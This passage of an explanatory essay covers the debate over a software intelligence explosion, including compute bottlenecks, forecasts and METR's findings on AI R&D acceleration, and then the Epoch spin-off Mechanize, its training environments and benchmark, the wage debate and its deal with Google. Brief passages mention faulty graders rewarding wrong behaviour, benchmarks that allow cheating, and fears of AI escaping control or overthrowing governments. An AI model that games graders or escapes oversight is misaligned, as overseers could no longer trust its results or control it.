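The drop from nearly 1 to 0.3 comes entirely from treating chips as a limit on experiments, and this is where the two sides disagree most. Erdil and Barnett noted that software efficiency and compute for experiments had both been growing 3 to 4× a year, which suggested that one depended on the other. Besiroglu pointed out that the labs with the most chips made most of the important discoveries, and that several of these, including the Transformer, were ways to use more hardware.

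Patel objected that OpenAI had once overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck and that a badly run lab can waste its chips.

The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, the same measure that matters for bottleneck tasks. Nobody has a good estimate of it, so Erdil and Barnett borrowed 0.7, the figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If thinking and experiments have equal weight and the elasticity σ is below 1, an unlimited number of researchers with a fixed supply of chips could speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 5 when σ is 0.7.

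Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), where he showed that a slightly higher elasticity of 0.83 would allow a speed-up of about 30×. With an elasticity of 1 or above, the speed-up has no ceiling. We can't determine from manufacturing data which of these values applies to AI labs.

One commenter on the essay argued that the ratio of researchers to compute had already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted this as evidence for weaker bottlenecks, but thought it was weaker evidence if labs are short of experiments nearly as large as their biggest training runs, rather than compute in general.

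That distinction matters because better software lets a lab run the same experiment with less compute. If last year's experiments now take a tenth of the compute, the lab can run more of them on the same chips, and the effective r in Ho and Whitfill's calculation goes back to nearly 1. Better software doesn't help in this way if the lab learns only from frontier-sized experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measured compute in two ways, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could substitute for compute when they measured compute in general, but not when they adjusted for the size of frontier models.

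Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. According to Patel, they said about a third as much as usual, whereas an elasticity of 0.7 with equal weights implies a tenth. Erdil was not persuaded, because a researcher who loses chips can still learn from everyone else's experiments, so the answers don't show what would happen if the whole industry had less compute.

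Ho and Whitfill want labs to run the missing experiments, such as giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets or measuring how much of the improvement comes from data. Besiroglu doubted that even these would settle the question, since labs rarely let people and chips get far out of balance.

### The case for a fast takeoff

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's companion model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumes that software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limits. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. This assumption largely determines how big the explosion can get.

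Kokotajlo and his co-authors turned the idea into a story, *AI 2027*, in 2025. He told Lawfare that companies in the story cause an intelligence explosion by automating AI research in 2027. They first build AI that can do all the programming. Without its help, people might need another five years to automate the rest of AI research, but the AI programmers greatly shorten that time.

Some critics also think Erdil ignores how much faster and cleverer than people AI could be. They argue that technology would surely advance more slowly if everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and nobody was brighter than today's median person, so they expect faster, cleverer minds to speed it up. Besiroglu replies that the world doesn't mainly lack good reasoning, and that new technologies also need supply chains, customers and complementary inventions in other industries.

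### Forecasts and how they changed

Erdil estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely. He based his 2025 timeline on how long Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would take to reach that much annual revenue. At its past growth rate, Nvidia would need seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so his median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

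He also gave a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

The gradualists disagreed about dates. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, and Barnett expected 10 to 15. Jaime Sevilla's 2024 forecast with colleagues covered the size of training runs, not when AI would reach a given ability.

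By November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. He and Kokotajlo compared their views in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel had published two related episodes that month: *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), about Patel's own forecast.

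| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 2025 | AI can do all remote work: around 2045 |
| Besiroglu | 2025 | The same, about five years sooner |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation: median 2040 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029: about 20% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same explosion before 2029: over 50% |
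| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down: 1 in 3 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Expects superintelligence by 2030 |

In the debate, Erdil gave a figure of "10-20%" over the next three years. He still named the software intelligence explosion as his main disagreement with Kokotajlo, and said the evidence was too thin for high confidence in it. Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear soon afterward.

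Erdil has moved some way towards him. In 2025 he put the chance of a runaway speed-up over a decade at 10%. He now puts it at up to 20% over three years, though he defined the event differently each time. Both guests thought even the lower probability was high enough that the world needed a plan.

### The 2025 premises in late 2026

Erdil's revenue premise has held up poorly so far. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in 2026. Erdil had already admitted in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that he had been too pessimistic about revenue and mathematics. He had once thought leading labs might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years, but now expected them to reach that level in 2028 or 2029. His forecast covers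 decades, so growth could still slow within that period.

Many others made the same mistake. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

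The order of events that the gradualists expected also looks less likely now. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the leading labs' code. Erdil had predicted that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, which it has not done.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has argued in a personal capacity that more code does not necessarily mean faster research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant programming would only double the researcher's output.

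Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, was cautious about the labs' published figures in September 2026. OpenAI had reported that its researchers' spending on Codex, its programming agent, was doubling every month. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Denain took this as some evidence that the researchers found Codex valuable, though they might simply have switched from ChatGPT. He did not see strong evidence of a software intelligence explosion within six months, but he thought the general case for AI speeding up AI research was strong enough to take seriously. He said he felt very uncertain about extinction risk, and mentioned the estimate of at least 10% by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

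Six weeks later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

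The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4× if it includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

If METR is right, AI research has sped up well before broad automation, contrary to what Erdil expected. The speed-up also surprised some of his opponents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent critic of the gradualist view, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year.

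The finding does not refute the argument about chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled in speed. Since part of that progress comes from larger training runs, algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, that requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easy ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

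But ten times as much labour would make algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast under Cotra's formula, and 2.4 times as fast with the elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used. METR's figures are too imprecise to distinguish between these results. Under Cotra's formula, research could keep speeding up as AI adds more labour. With an elasticity of 0.7, the speedup can't exceed 5 times, and a tenfold increase in labour already gets about halfway there.

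Nothing at Anthropic changes where past growth came from, so it doesn't affect the argument about R&D's share of the economy. Moravec's paradox also still has some support. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter without help by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

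In 2025 Besiroglu said he would change his mind if OpenAI reached $500 billion in revenue, or if an AI could download an unfamiliar video game from the online shop Steam and play it to the end. OpenAI's revenue is still far below that level, but Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by next year.

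## Why did three Epoch researchers found Mechanize, and who objected?

On 17 April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize, a company that aims for "the full automation of the economy". They had argued at Epoch that most of AI's value would come from ordinary work, and they founded the company on that view. In *Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they put the combined pay of American workers at about $18 trillion a year and that of all the world's workers at around $60 trillion. They wrote that AI could do little of this work because models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans without going wrong.

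Besiroglu became chief executive. The investors included Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe; Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* also lists Google's Jeff Dean.

### What Mechanize makes

Mechanize builds reinforcement learning environments for leading AI labs, which it does not name. The process has four steps:

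1. Engineers set up a simulated workplace, such as a computer with a large program on it and instructions to add a feature or find a fault.
2. They write a grader, which is software that checks the finished work and gives it a score.
3. The lab has its model attempt the task many times.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices it made in its best attempts become more likely.

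In a common version of the last step, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average. If four attempts score 20, 40, 40 and 60, the average is 40. The algorithm makes the choices in the best attempt more likely and those in the worst less likely, while the two attempts that match the average have no effect. If all four score zero, the model learns nothing, so the task must be hard but not impossible. A faulty grader can do real damage by training the model to repeat things it should not have been rewarded for.

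The company's work for the labs is confidential, but in May 2026 it published a similar task as a benchmark. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes the benchmark, in which an AI agent must write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console from 2001. An emulator is a program that lets one machine run software made for another. The agent has 24 hours to write it from scratch, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

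The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so pressing the same buttons at the same moments always produces the same game, which the grader relies on. Mechanize recorded sequences of button presses, such as ones that complete a game's first few levels. The grader runs each sequence on both the agent's emulator and Mesen2, an existing emulator known for its accuracy, and compares the two pictures frame by frame. Other tests check the sound and the behaviour of the simulated hardware, but the recorded games count most towards the score. Epoch AI now includes the test in its own collection of benchmarks, using results from the public leaderboard.

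Yang and colleagues did this work because they think most public benchmarks are badly made. OpenAI examined a set of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and found that nearly 60% of them had tests that would reject correct solutions. Other benchmarks make cheating easy, for example by leaving the answer in a project's version history. Yang and colleagues don't claim that their own test measures general programming ability.

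An emulator is also unusually easy to grade, since every frame has a right answer. In its launch announcement, Mechanize had promised to simulate much messier work, including coordination with colleagues and long tasks without clear criteria for success. Kevin Roose, who interviewed Besiroglu for The New York Times, doubted that the method would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* raises the same doubt, which the emulator test does not resolve.

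### Why the founders want automation soon

The founders expect full automation to make people much richer and want it as soon as possible. They also expect it to destroy the value of human labour. Barnett had explained why in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where he argued that wages could plausibly fall below what a person needs to survive.

His argument relies on diminishing returns, which the production function used earlier for explosive growth can illustrate. Suppose AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while the stock of machines and buildings stays the same. With α = 0.35, output rises by a factor of 100^0.65, or about 20. But each extra worker adds less, so the wage falls to 100^(−0.35), or about a fifth, of its old level. Society is far richer, but almost none of the new wealth reaches people through their pay. More machines or better technology would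 push wages back up, so the fall isn't certain, and Barnett described the argument as "not airtight".

In *Life after work* (2025), the three founders accept that wages may collapse and argue that most people will still be much better off. People also get income from property, investments and the state, and the founders expect all three to grow enormously. They compare the change to the end of child labour. Farm families once needed their children's work, but machines made families rich enough to send the children to school.

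They use Qatar as a model for life after full automation. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, and most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They write that all of humanity could live like Qatari citizens, with trillions of AI workers and robots doing the work that migrants do in Qatar. They treat a tenfold rise in GDP as a conservative estimate. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

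That calculation leaves out the effect of falling wages on tax revenue. The United States gets most of its federal revenue from income and payroll taxes, and much of that comes from wages. If wages collapsed, revenue would keep up with GDP only if Congress taxed the owners of AI and other capital much more heavily.

Barnett and colleagues expect governments to do something like this. Rich countries have raised public social spending from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. Wealthy people would presumably have stopped the increase if they could, so the founders conclude that the rich have less political power than many believe. They admit that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. The essay offers much less reassurance for people elsewhere, who make up most of the world's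 population.

The founders also deny that companies can choose between AI that helps workers and AI that fully replaces them. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) calls this a false choice. It argues that somebody will build agents that can do a whole job because they are so much more useful than tools, and that a company can only decide whether to hasten the process or wait for others.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism* that societies can steer technology by developing some kinds sooner than others. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the essay treats humanity's poor record of coordination as permanent. He argued that a civilisation could choose its path if it became better at coordinating, and he accused the founders of inventing clever justifications for doing harm. Another commenter pointed out that the founders had held similar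 views well before they had a company to defend.

Even if full automation is inevitable, the founders' conclusion doesn't follow. They themselves say that people can hasten automation, so its date isn't fixed, and the date matters a great deal to anyone who thinks society needs time to prepare.

### Does it speed up dangerous AI?

The announcement angered many people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, called Besiroglu a traitor. "This is the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI!" she wrote on X, Fortune reported.

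Her side argues that better training environments produce more capable agents, and that more capable agents leave researchers less time to learn how to control them. Some critics added that nobody could automate the whole economy without also helping others build superhuman AI researchers.

One investor defended Mechanize by saying he worried far more about the "geniuses in a data center" that the big labs wanted than about AI that does useful work. But the company started with programming, which is a large part of an AI researcher's job, so its environments help build both kinds of AI. Other defenders thought the critics were taking a start-up's advertising too seriously, since new companies often announce wild ambitions and seldom achieve them. The founders consider the risk from AI overrated and delay very harmful, because people would go without better medicine and greater wealth. Barnett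 had said so publicly for years.

A second complaint was about money. Epoch had taken grants from Open Philanthropy and sought donations and staff among effective altruists, a community that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about AI. In early 2023 it was raising funds to last until September 2025. Some of those donors may have given out of concern for safety and so funded work that prepared Mechanize's three founders to speed up AI. One commenter suggested that if an organisation's outlook changes after it raises money, it may have a duty to return what it hasn't spent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

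The main reply was that Epoch had never been a safety organisation. It had promised data and forecasts, and donors received them. No one identified a specific commitment that Epoch or the founders had broken. This answers the charge of betrayal well, but it won't console donors who would have given their money elsewhere. Epoch had appealed to a community known for its concern about AI, and many readers reasonably assumed it shared that concern. Epoch also reposted the launch announcement and wished the founders well, which some people took as an endorsement.

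### What Jaime Sevilla thinks

Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed at Epoch and explained his position in the online argument that followed. He supports faster AI development on balance, so that people can benefit sooner. He is not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, and worries more about a few people gaining too much power and about "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as the economy and the state stop depending on them.

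He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He stressed that these views were his own, not Epoch's. *AI 2027*, whose outlook he rejects, relies heavily on Epoch's data.

His reasons were partly personal. Explosive growth in 10 years instead of 20 might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. He also would not wait 100 years to cut the chance that AI turns out badly for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then. He would seriously consider it for a hundredfold reduction.

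Some effective altruists were dismayed, because they try to give everyone's interests equal weight, including those of people not yet born. Others replied that hardly anyone is that impartial, and that if AI arrives early for Sevilla's family, it arrives early for everyone else too. Still, the trade-off Sevilla would accept puts the lives of people alive now ahead of a large reduction in risk to future generations. Many people would make the same choice, but donors focused on the long-term future would expect a different one.

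### The dispute over FrontierMath

Critics were already suspicious of Epoch's independence when Mechanize launched. In November 2024, Epoch had released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original problems written by professional mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

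Some of the mathematicians had not known who they were working for. The secrecy also made o3's result harder to trust. A company that can see a test's questions can use them to choose which version of a model to release or what other data to train it on, even if it never trains on the questions themselves.

Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, admitted in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch said it would withhold a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check results independently, and it promised to tell future contributors from the start who was paying and who would see their work.

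These were sensible changes, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But Mechanize launched only three months later, with the man who had apologized as its chief executive. People who already distrusted Epoch saw it as a second undisclosed connection to the industry, although the founders announced this one themselves.

### Who would own the robots?

People with no particular fear of an AI takeover objected that workers would lose their incomes to whoever owned the AI. TechCrunch raised this at the launch, and Slashdot's *Famed AI Researcher Launches Controversial Startup to Replace All Human Workers Everywhere* (2025) summarises its report. TechCrunch granted that everyone might prosper if each worker had AI agents to help, but Mechanize isn't aiming for that, since its founders argue that agents will replace workers altogether.

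Barnett defended the ethics of this by arguing that a large enough gain in society's wealth outweighs the harm of people losing their jobs. That argument would persuade more people if those who lost their jobs could count on a share of the gain. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* cites an essay co-written by Patel, one of Mechanize's own investors, for the view that full automation would probably make the future extremely unequal. The paper adds that people may keep some income from work in which being human is part of the point, such as giving a concert.

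The worry is about power as well as income. Workers have power over those who need them, because they can strike and because governments depend on their taxes. On one view of history, as Leicht explains in *AI & Jobs*, ordinary people won their rights largely because the powerful needed their labour or feared their violence. AI workers would remove the first reason, and autonomous weapons could remove the second. Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which governments that live off oil can neglect their people.

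This is a serious problem for the comparison with Qatar. Qatar looks after its citizens without needing much of their labour, but other oil states have treated their people far worse. The founders' evidence on social spending has a similar weakness, since it all comes from a period when governments and employers needed workers. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller agrees with the founders that technology largely shapes society, and for that reason doubts that citizens whose labour nobody needs can rely on good treatment.

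### The deal with Google

Investors were more enthusiastic. In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, selling less than 2% of the company. In August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology, but not buy the company. The licence would be non-exclusive, so Mechanize could also sell the technology to others. Large companies like such deals partly because they attract less antitrust scrutiny than a takeover (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

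Google completed the deal in September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved there too. Most of the recruits work on mid-training, a stage between a model's general training on text and its final training for particular uses. IT之家 gives no final price but reports that Mechanize will continue without its founding team, under a new chief executive, Assadi. Erdil was also at DeepMind by November, but Barnett's next job is not public.

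The deal weakens the defence that Mechanize was too small to matter. Google was struggling to match OpenAI and Anthropic at programming, and it was willing to discuss paying three times Mechanize's April valuation for help. Two of the three founders now work for Google, which is trying to build the "geniuses in a data center" they had bet against. It is unclear how much sooner the deal will bring powerful AI, since Google already had many engineers working on the same problem.
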